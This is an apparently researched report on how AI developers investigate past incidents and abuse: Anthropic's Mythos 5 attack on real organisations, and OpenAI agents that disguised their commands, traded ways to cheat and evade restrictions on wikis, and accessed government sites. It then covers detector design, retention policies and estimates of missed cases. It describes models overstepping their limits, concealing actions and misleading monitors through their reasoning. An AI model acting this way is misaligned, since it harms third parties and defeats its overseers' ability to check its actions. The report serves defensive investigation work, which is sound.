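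Two experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript were a major reason the company changed its mind. In one, researchers showed each piece of output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the output to be real. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly but mostly failed to do so while pursuing the task.

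In the other experiment, the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief fully explained the behavior, correcting it should have made more difference. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet, and not a copy, stopped the model from using its original route.

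Anthropic is still unsure how to describe this. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It is less sure of the replays than of the written reasoning, because small details of the set-up can affect the replays.

A reassuring finding from July also looks weaker now. Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, but cautioned that three incidents were too few to establish a pattern. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. A single transcript may therefore show behaviour quite unlike what a model usually does.

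This suggests that a look-back review should separate the question of what happened from the question of why. Anthropic needed a day to establish that Claude had attacked three organisations, which was enough to warn them. It needed about six more weeks and a set of experiments to reach a better explanation of the attacks, and it still corrected two factual details the day after publication. A company can send the warnings first, as long as it does not also commit to an explanation it has not tested.

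The model's reasoning can also mislead the reviewer's tools. Anthropic tested whether a monitor it uses to check internal transcripts after the fact would have caught the incidents. The monitor is largely a Claude model instructed to look for sabotage and reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it concluded from the chain of thought that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A user's cover story in a jailbreak might fool an automated reviewer in a similar way.

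Removing the reasoning does not always help. With the internal research model, the monitor would probably have caught the incident only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. A reviewer with the resources should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack exercise. If reviewers had used them to search old evaluations, the filters would presumably have flagged the harmless exercises too, leaving nearly as much to read as before.

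### What came out about OpenAI's agents

The findings of OpenAI's review have become public gradually, and outsiders made some of them first. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood, another AI safety research group, investigated the behaviour of roughly 1,200 agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Agents had also developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, which altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined. OpenAI's reviewers therefore could not always trust the recorded commands, whereas Anthropic's could, because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions.

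The next case involved DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Outside researchers traced more than 15,000 edits there to OpenAI agents, which had used the site as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around the company's restrictions. The edits dated from May, and Reuters reported the findings on 4 September. The Next Web notes that no automated monitoring had caught the activity, and that OpenAI officials had known of it for weeks without making it public.

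People found more sites after the story was published. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had identified further websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), said there were more than ten previously undisclosed sites, based on six independent investigations and data that Reuters had reviewed. It also said the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

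In August, OpenAI's wider review found a more sensitive case from June, in which an agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, at least ten days after OpenAI did. Anthropic had taken three days to notify the organisations in its first three incidents.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways. The models had used public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the agency's data or systems.

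Critics objected mainly to the delays. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says in its headline that the company "stayed quiet about it for weeks". The Next Web argued that OpenAI had been publishing general categories of risk, such as its model Astra sometimes evading oversight, while withholding specific instances of the same behaviour.

OpenAI said publicly in late September that its review was still under way and that it was notifying organisations whenever it identified a potential impact on their systems. It said such a notice did not necessarily mean that a security incident had occurred. Most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents read public pages to answer questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen. OpenAI also introduced a framework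 for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

These points about severity are reasonable, and a company may need time to find out whether its own agents made an odd edit on a wiki, but neither explains why the company kept quiet after it knew. Silence makes it harder for website operators to search their own logs, because they don't know what to look for. Within a week of the Reuters story, researchers had found more than ten other sites, and some of that work could have begun weeks earlier.

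### What outside investigators have added

MPR News reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, used data on the open web to find activity on US government sites that did not appear in OpenAI's disclosure about the SEC and the Census Bureau. Transluce concluded that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said its own reviews had found no impact on its website or databases.

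Transluce also reported unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at some state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. It judged that the models had used sites in unintended ways and sometimes violated explicit usage policies. It shared some of its material with OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the report.

Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, because a trace on a public website does not always show who ran the agent. OpenAI could compare the traces with its own logs.

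METR's work for the two companies gave it access to some of those internal records, on different terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR (2026) could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and METR added a statement on whether anything important was missing that it could not describe. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

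Anthropic announced that METR would have wider access for the investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic that are easy to mistake for the results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is based solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The second piece, published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to the Indian Express'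 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The investigation has arguably been useful already, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. It would contribute most by testing the claim that 481 million transcripts contain no fifth case. METR could do that by drawing its own sample from the roughly 472 million that the first stage set aside and Claude never reviewed.

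## How is past abuse found in stored conversations?

Anthropic's search of 481 million test transcripts could start from web addresses, which a simple program can recognise. But jailbreaks and hidden instructions are written in ordinary language that an attacker can reword, so a provider first has to work out what a past case would look like. The provider can then run a *retroactive scan*, applying a new detector to records stored before the detector existed.

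A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. When real cases are very rare, false alarms will far outnumber them even if specificity is only slightly below 100%.

### From a report to a detector

The provider first suspends routine deletion and copies its records, starting with the oldest. The copy must include prompts, outputs, tool records and account data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that classifies an agent's session after it has ended, which suits incident investigation. The detector uses the names of the tools, their inputs from the agent and their results. A detector limited to metadata did not perform well enough, so a provider that logs only which tools ran may have too little to search.

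*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends analysing the first prompts and the agent's planning as they come in, by grouping similar texts and labelling their apparent intent. Reviewers can use these labels to start a later search quickly, but they should still scan the original text because the labelling tools predate the discovery of the flaw.

A preserved copy of conversations is also a privacy risk. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) advises companies to encrypt detection results, restrict access to them and keep them only as long as the purpose requires. A copy of whole conversations needs at least as much protection.

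Next, the team reproduces the flaw on the old version of the system and turns the report into indicators. These range from narrow to broad:

- **The reported wording.** A text search finds exact copies quickly. It misses paraphrases and translations.
- **The structure of the prompt.** Many jailbreaks keep the same frame and change only the request inside it. A search for the frame finds reworded copies but misses attacks that use a different one.
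- **The result.** The model gave an answer it should have refused, or an agent sent data to an unfamiliar address. This can reveal methods nobody has reported, but it misses disguised answers and flags some legitimate work.
- **The behaviour of the account.** Someone developing an attack may send many near-identical prompts in an hour. Someone who copies a finished attack may need only one.

Indicators of the result offer the best chance of finding variants that the report did not describe, and some experimental evidence supports relying on them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, the user split a harmful task into requests that each looked harmless, and in others, a tool returned text with hidden instructions. The table shows the results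 for four of the monitors, all running on the same model and limited to flagging at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor read and judged | Split-up harmful tasks caught | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| The current message; the agent's action in it | 78% | 82% |
| The whole conversation so far; what the tasks add up to | 96% | None within the limit, since it flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts |
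| The whole conversation so far; the agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotations that another model call had picked out | 93% | 99.5% |

The monitor that judged the combined effect of the tasks did best on split-up tasks, but was little better than chance at recognising successful prompt injections. This is partly because the harmless transcripts in the test contained the same malicious text, but the agent ignored it and finished the user's task. A monitor can distinguish these cases from successful injections by looking at the agent's actions, but not by reacting to the malicious text. A reviewer of old records has the same problem, because most attempts to exploit a flaw may have failed.

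Even the monitors that judged actions often flagged refusals. The researchers also made versions of the split-up tasks in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and these monitors still flagged 28–48% of them on most models. A count of flags therefore includes some failed attempts. Reviewers should record those separately, since a user who failed once may have succeeded later.

One model wrote all the transcripts in this benchmark, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary. They also penalise monitors for flagging a conversation too early or too late. Timing matters for live blocking but much less for a look-back, where the harm is already done and the reviewer can read the whole conversation. The 10% limit is a more serious obstacle, because it would allow 20 million false alarms in the running example.

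A detector made for the specific flaw should miss fewer cases of abuse than a general safety filter. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), monitors varied widely in how much harm they detected, depending on whether their classifiers had been trained for the task. The comparison used different datasets, so training may not explain the whole difference. It is still a reason to build a new detector instead of rerunning the general filter, which the attack may have got past the first time.

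However, a specialised detector is more likely to miss variants of the attack. To measure this, the team can write several families of variants, build the detector with some of them and test it on the others. If it catches 95% of variants from familiar families and 30% from unfamiliar ones, the company should report both figures, because nobody knows which kind past attackers used.

### Scanning in two stages

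Suppose all 200 million conversations in the running example are still readable, and 200 of them contain a real exploit. A detector that uses little compute checks every conversation, a slower and more careful one checks those the first has flagged, and people read the ones that are still flagged.

| Stage | Real cases passed on | Harmless conversations passed on | Real cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
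| All stored conversations | 200 | 199,999,800 | – |
| First detector: 95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 190 | About 200,000 | 10 |
| Second detector: 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 171 | About 200 | 19 |

After the first stage, only about one in 1,050 flagged conversations contains abuse. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. After the second stage, 371 conversations remain, nearly half of which contain abuse, and one person could read them in about 31 hours. The second stage also misses another 19 cases, which brings overall sensitivity to 95% × 90% = 85.5%.

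The calculation assumes that the second detector does as well on the flagged conversations as on others. That is optimistic, because the 200,000 harmless conversations are the ones that looked most like attacks. If its specificity on them were 95% instead of 99.9%, people would have 10,000 false alarms to read instead of 200. A strange variant of an attack that gets past one detector may also get past the other.

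It helps if the two detectors work differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model. The probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a separate classifier let fewer attacks through.

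Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, scoring queries without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was a false alarm, the system's specificity would have been about 99.95%. This is good for a live filter, but the two stages in the running example together reach 99.9999%. At a flag rate of 0.05%, people would have to read about 100,000 of 200 million conversations. The running example is realistic only if a detector for one flaw can be much more selective than a filter for a whole field of dangerous knowledge.

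Cunningham and colleagues also report that testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. They define this as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The results show that the system is hard to beat, but they do not measure what share of past abuse it would detect, because the testers were trying to get past it and most of their attempts may have produced nothing harmful.

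Anthropic's previous classifiers read prompts and answers separately, and tests found that they missed two kinds of attack. One scattered a harmful request among harmless material, and the other got the model to disguise its answer. A classifier that read each answer together with its prompt had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, although the counts were small (two in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000). To review past conversations, a provider should therefore keep each answer linked to its prompt and scan them together.

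Google DeepMind has had similar results with probes for cyber misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe handles the clear cases and a larger model handles the uncertain ones. The combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

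Their probes did poorly on long prompts when trained on short ones, partly because averaging scores over a long text dilutes the signal from a brief harmful passage. New designs did better on long prompts, but only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and conversations with many turns. The probes also read only the user's input, so they cannot show whether the model complied.

A provider cannot simply reuse a live system's settings or compute estimates for a look-back. Live filters interrupt people, so Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms most heavily when choosing thresholds. A retroactive scan interrupts nobody, so its first stage can flag more. Probes need little extra computation in live use because the model has already computed the activations. If the provider did not store those activations, it has to run the old conversations through the model again. The probe works only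 with the model it was trained on, which is another reason to keep the old version.

### Reviewing what the scan flags

A language model can do the second stage because it can read a long exchange and explain why it seems suspicious, but it can also be persuaded to drop a correct suspicion. Anthropic's offline monitor largely missed the Mythos 5 attack until researchers removed the attacking model's stated reasoning. In that monitor, a Claude Opus 4.8 model with written instructions first read the transcript, and a second-stage filter then checked its flags. The filter could not correct the first stage's misses because it received only what the first stage had passed on.

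The same tests also support scoring a conversation both with and without the stated reasoning. When researchers ran Anthropic's cyber classifiers on the models' actions alone, leaving out the opening instructions, each classifier flagged over 40% of the turns in every transcript. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the public internet, so the scores did not separate the exercise from the real attack, but they show that actions alone can give a strong signal. In a look-back, the score without the stated reasoning should also leave out the user's explanations, and a person should read the conversation if either score is high.

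The people who make the final decision also make mistakes. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. That task differs from reading chats, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may well develop the same habit. If the readers in the running example wrongly dismissed one real case in ten, the number found would fall from 171 to about 154, and overall sensitivity from 85.5% to 77%. Having a second person read a random sample of the dismissed conversations would show whether this is happening.

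*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, which concerns conversations that may be psychologically harmful, warns against using automated detections to judge individual users. Likewise, in a look-back after a jailbreak, a flag is only a reason to read the conversation, and any suspension should be based on what the reviewer finds there.

### Following linked accounts

A confirmed case identifies an account, and the rest of that account's history is a much better place to search than the general traffic. Suppose the 200 exploits came from 40 accounts that used the flaw five times each. If the scan misses 14.5% of cases at random, it has about a one in 16,000 chance of missing all five from one account. The reviewers would almost certainly find every account, and could then read its other conversations to recover the 29 missed cases. In practice, though, one person's attempts tend to resemble each other,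 so if the detector misses one it may miss them all. The histories would also contain no other exploits if each exploit came from a different account.

Reviewers can also follow links between accounts, such as shared payment details, network addresses or unusual prompts. This catches people who spread their activity over several accounts, and it can reveal a harmful task that somebody split across conversations. A shared network address can be misleading, however, because everyone in a university or office may use the same one.

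Anthropic has shown that such groups can be visible when individual conversations look harmless. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system for studying how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups the summaries by meaning.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
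4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes any group whose description still contains private information.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switched off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and allowed a small number of authorised staff to trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that produced keywords for search-engine spam, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Another group of accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. A search for matching text would have missed some of the groups.

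Clio also provided a rare check of safety classifiers on real conversations. The classifiers flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes, and 60% of another in which users asked for extremely violent and sexual fiction. The classifiers were compared against another model's scores, and Tamkin and colleagues note that the model users were talking to may have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed. Even so, these figures are a reason not to assume 95% sensitivity for a detector that nobody has tested on real traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged some job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

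The Clio paper describes the tool as not useful for finding rare behaviour such as "a single example of extreme misuse". In the running example, a random sample of a million conversations would contain about one real exploit, which is too few to form a group. The company could instead analyse all 200 million conversations for about $98,000, at the paper's estimate of $48.81 per 100,000, but if the 200 exploits differed from each other, they might still be lost in larger groups of other conversations.

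Grouping the roughly 200,000 conversations that the first detector flagged would be more promising. Real cases would make up one in 1,050 of these instead of one in a million, and reviewers could recognise whole groups of game statistics or job applications at once. They should still sample each group before setting it aside, in case an attacker used a game as a cover story.

Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights on 24 August 2026, according to a note on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), three outside research teams each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting categories. A poorly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. Some questions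 that had worked on a public set of chats gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which differs from the public set. A company that tests a new detector only on public data could get misleading results too.

According to Anthropic's appendix, the pilot covered only consumer accounts, not Team, Enterprise or API customers, and employees checked every group by hand before sharing it. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outside researchers from using the published data to look for past jailbreaks.

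The privacy protections may not always hold. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. By planting their own conversations, they got the system to reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the chats they targeted. Anthropic's outside auditors had been unable to identify any users in the pilot data, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations. They mention URANIA, a system that offers formal privacy guarantees. Such guarantees typically limit how much any one conversation can affect the results, which would also tend to hide a single case of abuse.

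Their experiment also matters for look-back reviews because a stored conversation can contain text that misleads the model reading it, even if the attacker wrote it for a different model. The reviewing model should therefore have no access to tools or other users' data, and its verdict alone should not be enough to clear a conversation that contains suspected instructions.

### Watching who runs into the new block

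The provider can keep looking for people who exploited the flaw after fixing it. Someone who relied on the flaw may try it several more times after it stops working. If the provider records these attempts, it can review the earlier conversations of the accounts involved.

Blocked attempts are most informative between the fix and the method's publication. In that period, the people who know the method are mainly the researcher who reported it, the company's own testers and anyone who found it independently. After publication, curious users and copycats will also run into the block, so an attempt is much weaker evidence of what the account did before the fix.

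Suppose 300 accounts trigger the block in that time and each has 100 stored conversations. The reviewers then have 30,000 conversations to search instead of the full 200 million, so they can send a much larger share to a careful model. Some of the accounts will be harmless, because a block can also stop legitimate requests.

This method misses anyone who got what they wanted and left, opened a new account, or noticed the block and changed technique. It also works badly for prompt injection, because the blocked request comes from the victim's account. In that case, the provider can start from the source of the hidden instructions, such as an email sender or a web address, and search for other users whose assistants read material from it.

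### Estimating what the search missed

Once the scan is complete, the company will want to know how many cases there were in total. A formula published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, for tests that screen people for disease, corrects the share of flagged cases for the errors of the test:

**True prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The first detector flagged 200,190 of 200 million conversations, or 0.100095%. With 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the formula gives (0.00100095 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00000095 / 0.949, or about one in a million, which corresponds to the correct total of 200.

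The estimate is reliable only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. If the company believes it is 99.9% but the true figure is 99.89%, the detector will produce about 20,000 more false alarms than expected. The formula will include them as real cases, raising the estimate by 0.0001 / 0.949 × 200 million, or about 21,000. If the true specificity is 99.91%, the estimate falls by the same amount, to less than zero.

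Better testing can only partly reduce this error. To measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need to run the detector on about 380,000 conversations known to be harmless. To reduce the error to 200 cases, it would need over 4 billion conversations, about 21 times as many as it has. The test conversations would also have to resemble the real ones. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* warns that a detector's calibration depends on the data and should not be assumed to stay the same on live traffic.

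A company should therefore not estimate rare abuse from the number of raw flags. Confirmed cases give a better estimate because human review removes nearly all the false alarms. If the specificity after review is effectively 100%, the formula reduces to the number of confirmed cases divided by the overall sensitivity, which gives 171 / 0.855 = 200.

This estimate is accurate only if the assumed sensitivity is, and variants of the reported method can make it badly wrong. Suppose 150 of the 200 exploits used the reported method, and 50 used a variant that the first detector catches only 20% of the time. The two stages would find about 128 of the 150 and nine of the 50. Dividing the total of 137 by the assumed sensitivity of 0.855, the company would estimate 160 exploits, 40 too few.

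The accounts that hit the new block provide a partial check on the scan's sensitivity, because they are a different way of finding past cases. Suppose their histories contain 50 confirmed exploits. If the scan had already found 43 of them, its sensitivity to those cases was 86%, close to what the company assumed. If it had found only 20, its sensitivity may be nearer 40%, and the 171 confirmed cases would suggest a total of about 430. But people who retry the reported method probably used it before, so these accounts are likely to contain the cases the detector is best at finding, and even a good match does not rule out unknown variants.

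The company could also read a random sample of conversations, whether or not the detector flagged them. This avoids relying on the indicators, but finding no cases in the sample would not rule out abuse. According to the *rule of three*, if a random sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a sample of this size would have about a 5% chance of containing no cases. For a sample of 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, or about 60,000 cases in 200 million conversations.

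The rule also assumes that readers recognise every case. If they recognise only four in five, the limit rises to about 75,000 cases. Even perfect readers would have to find no cases in a random sample of 3 million conversations to lower the limit to 200. A sample of conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold is more likely to turn up missed cases, but it would miss any variant that the detector scored as completely harmless.

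## What can be established when the records are missing or cannot be read?

In the running example, the company could still read all 200 million conversations when it ran the two-stage scan. Suppose instead that it deletes conversations after 30 days, so those from the first 10 of the 40 days are gone, and that 15% of its traffic comes from customers whose prompts it never stores. *Coverage*, the share of interactions in the exposure window that a review can read, is then 30/40 × 85% = 63.75%. The company can search 127.5 million conversations but not the other 72.5 million.

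Someone else may be able to read some of the records that the model's developer cannot. A business customer may have kept its own copy, or a cloud company may hold logs that the developer lacks. If no text survives, indirect traces can sometimes show that an attack took place, but they are much less reliable for showing that none did.

### How long providers keep conversations

Companies often keep consumer chats for a long time. OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation in the user's account until the user deletes it, then normally removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google deletes consumer Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini*.

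A careful abuser can shorten these periods. Someone who used a flaw on the first day and deleted the chat that evening might leave no record by day 31, although OpenAI may keep deleted chats longer for security reasons. When a Gemini user turned off activity saving, Google (2025) kept new conversations for only 72 hours.

Businesses usually reach a model through an *API*, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. Retention periods for this traffic are shorter, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Abuse monitoring* show. Anthropic has separate rules for its most capable models, which it lists in *Covered Models*.

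Microsoft's retention period is harder to establish. In February 2025, a customer pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft had removed a statement about 30-day storage from its privacy page (Simon, 2025). A Microsoft employee replied that the company still kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days (Singh, 2025).

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Exceptions |
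|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; no text for approved zero-retention customers |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years and its safety scores up to 7 years; no text under a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty; temporary zero retention for some customers |
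| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Longer periods not listed |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Not logged | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days, but by default not from customers with a master agreement |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and newer OpenAI models, on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for some approved projects |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, as of February 2025 (Singh) | Up to 30 days | No text for customers approved for modified monitoring |

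If the company in the running example kept conversations for 55 days, as Google does for the Gemini API, it would have lost none of the 40 days and its coverage would be 85%. But which records are kept depends on the route to the model as well as on the model. If a business sends a prompt to most Gemini models through Google Cloud, Google may log it only after a classifier flags something suspicious. If the classifier missed a jailbreak, Google would have no prompt to search.

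Exceptions for flagged content have the same weakness. Anthropic could still read conversations from the ten days of deleted records if its classifiers had flagged them at the time. But if a jailbreak got past the classifiers, the resulting conversations would have no flag, and Anthropic would have deleted them on schedule. The surviving records would therefore be a poor sample of the conversations from those ten days.

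Providers can sometimes suspend deletion. OpenAI may keep its abuse-monitoring logs longer if reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Anthropic may keep API data longer if it needs the data to enforce its usage policy. A serious new flaw would plausibly meet both conditions. If the company in the running example took a week to suspend deletion, it would have 23 days of the window left instead of 30, and its coverage would fall from 64% to 49%.

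### Who can still read the conversations

Under *zero data retention*, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI offers this only to approved API customers. Its automated checks still examine each request, but only one interaction at a time, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Because the text is not stored, OpenAI cannot later run a new detector on these interactions.

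Reviewers should check which features an account used before concluding that none of its records remain. Some OpenAI features store conversations until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero retention for everything else. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through its Files API. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's retention arrangement.

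Anthropic at first ruled out zero data retention for its Fable and Mythos models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when somebody tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2026 that it could safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

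By November, Anthropic was temporarily offering some customers zero retention on its Fable models for their internal applications. Reviewers of a Fable jailbreak from that month might therefore have less to read than reviewers of one from June.

Both companies are also introducing systems that keep records but put them under the customer's control. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the text on the customer's own infrastructure. Another option, still in development in August, keeps it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share any text.

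Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can likewise keep records in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send warnings directly to the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

These systems could support a look-back review much better than zero retention, because the text survives and a machine can read it. The provider would have to run a detector for the new flaw over the older records, and neither company describes such a scan in its announcement. Alerts from before the fix are a weak substitute, since the systems that raised them were not designed to detect this flaw.

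Google has chosen not to encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customers' keys, so it can still read them even if a business encrypts its other data that way.

When a business uses a model through another company's cloud, the developer who hears about the flaw may not hold the records. Retained conversations with Fable and Mythos stay with Amazon for Amazon Bedrock customers and with Google for Google Cloud customers. Google, however, requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Singh wrote that OpenAI had no access to the prompts stored on Azure. Under that arrangement, if a researcher reported a jailbreak to OpenAI, OpenAI would need to tell Microsoft what to look for, and Microsoft would have to search Azure's records.

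The developer of an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, is in the weakest position because it receives no prompts from people who run their own copies. Even on rented machines, the customer may be in control. Microsoft, for example, offers an arrangement that puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines, with the customer managing the infrastructure. The only conversation records may then be those the customer chose to keep, and a customer who abuses the model can delete them. The developer also cannot repair old copies, so the exposure window stays open for as long as people run them.

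### Asking customers to search

Many customers have records that could fill part of the gap. Developers who use the Gemini API, for example, have logs separate from Google's. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing* guide, logging has been on by default since 26 October 2026 for the main type of request in new projects. These logs expire after 55 days by default under Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* policy.

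Organisations that give their staff a chat assistant may have more records. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period, and OpenAI lets the owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace set a retention period of 90 days or more. Customers should leave these settings unchanged after a flaw is found, because if a Claude Enterprise customer shortens its retention period, Anthropic schedules everything outside the new period for permanent deletion as soon as the change is saved.

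The provider has to supply indicators, because a customer cannot search for a method it has never seen. For a prompt injection, an indicator can be as simple as the address where stolen data was sent. For a jailbreak, useful indicators may reveal how to carry it out, and because the fix is only partial, someone who receives them may find a variant that still works. The provider could instead send a detector that the customer runs on its own machines, but a skilled customer might still work out what it detects.

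Customers also differ in how much they want to find. A business whose assistant leaked its files has a strong reason to look. If the customer or its employees used the jailbreak, the provider is asking the customer to search for evidence against itself. OpenAI's terms make customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, but this does not give OpenAI a way to check what those customers report.

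In the running example, suppose customers accounting for half of the zero-retention traffic have logs for all 40 days and search them properly. Coverage rises by 7.5 percentage points to about 71%. This is an improvement, but the company deleted most of the missing conversations, and asking these customers recovers none of those.

### Indirect traces

Safety scores may still be available after the conversations have been deleted. Anthropic, for example, keeps the scores of flagged chats for up to five years longer than the text. Reviewers who have confirmed cases in chats they can still read could check how the old classifier scored those accounts, then search for the same pattern where only scores remain. A pattern can be ambiguous, though, because a user whose prompts were often flagged and then never flagged may have found wording that got past the classifier or may have given up.

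OpenAI stores classifier outputs in its abuse-monitoring logs, so they are normally deleted within 30 days along with the text. They may be more useful for customers with zero retention, because OpenAI leaves those customers' content out of the logs but seems able to keep some of the outputs. It also holds account information and usage statistics that contain no customer content. These statistics might show a burst of requests from a quiet account, which could be an automated attack or the launch of a new product.

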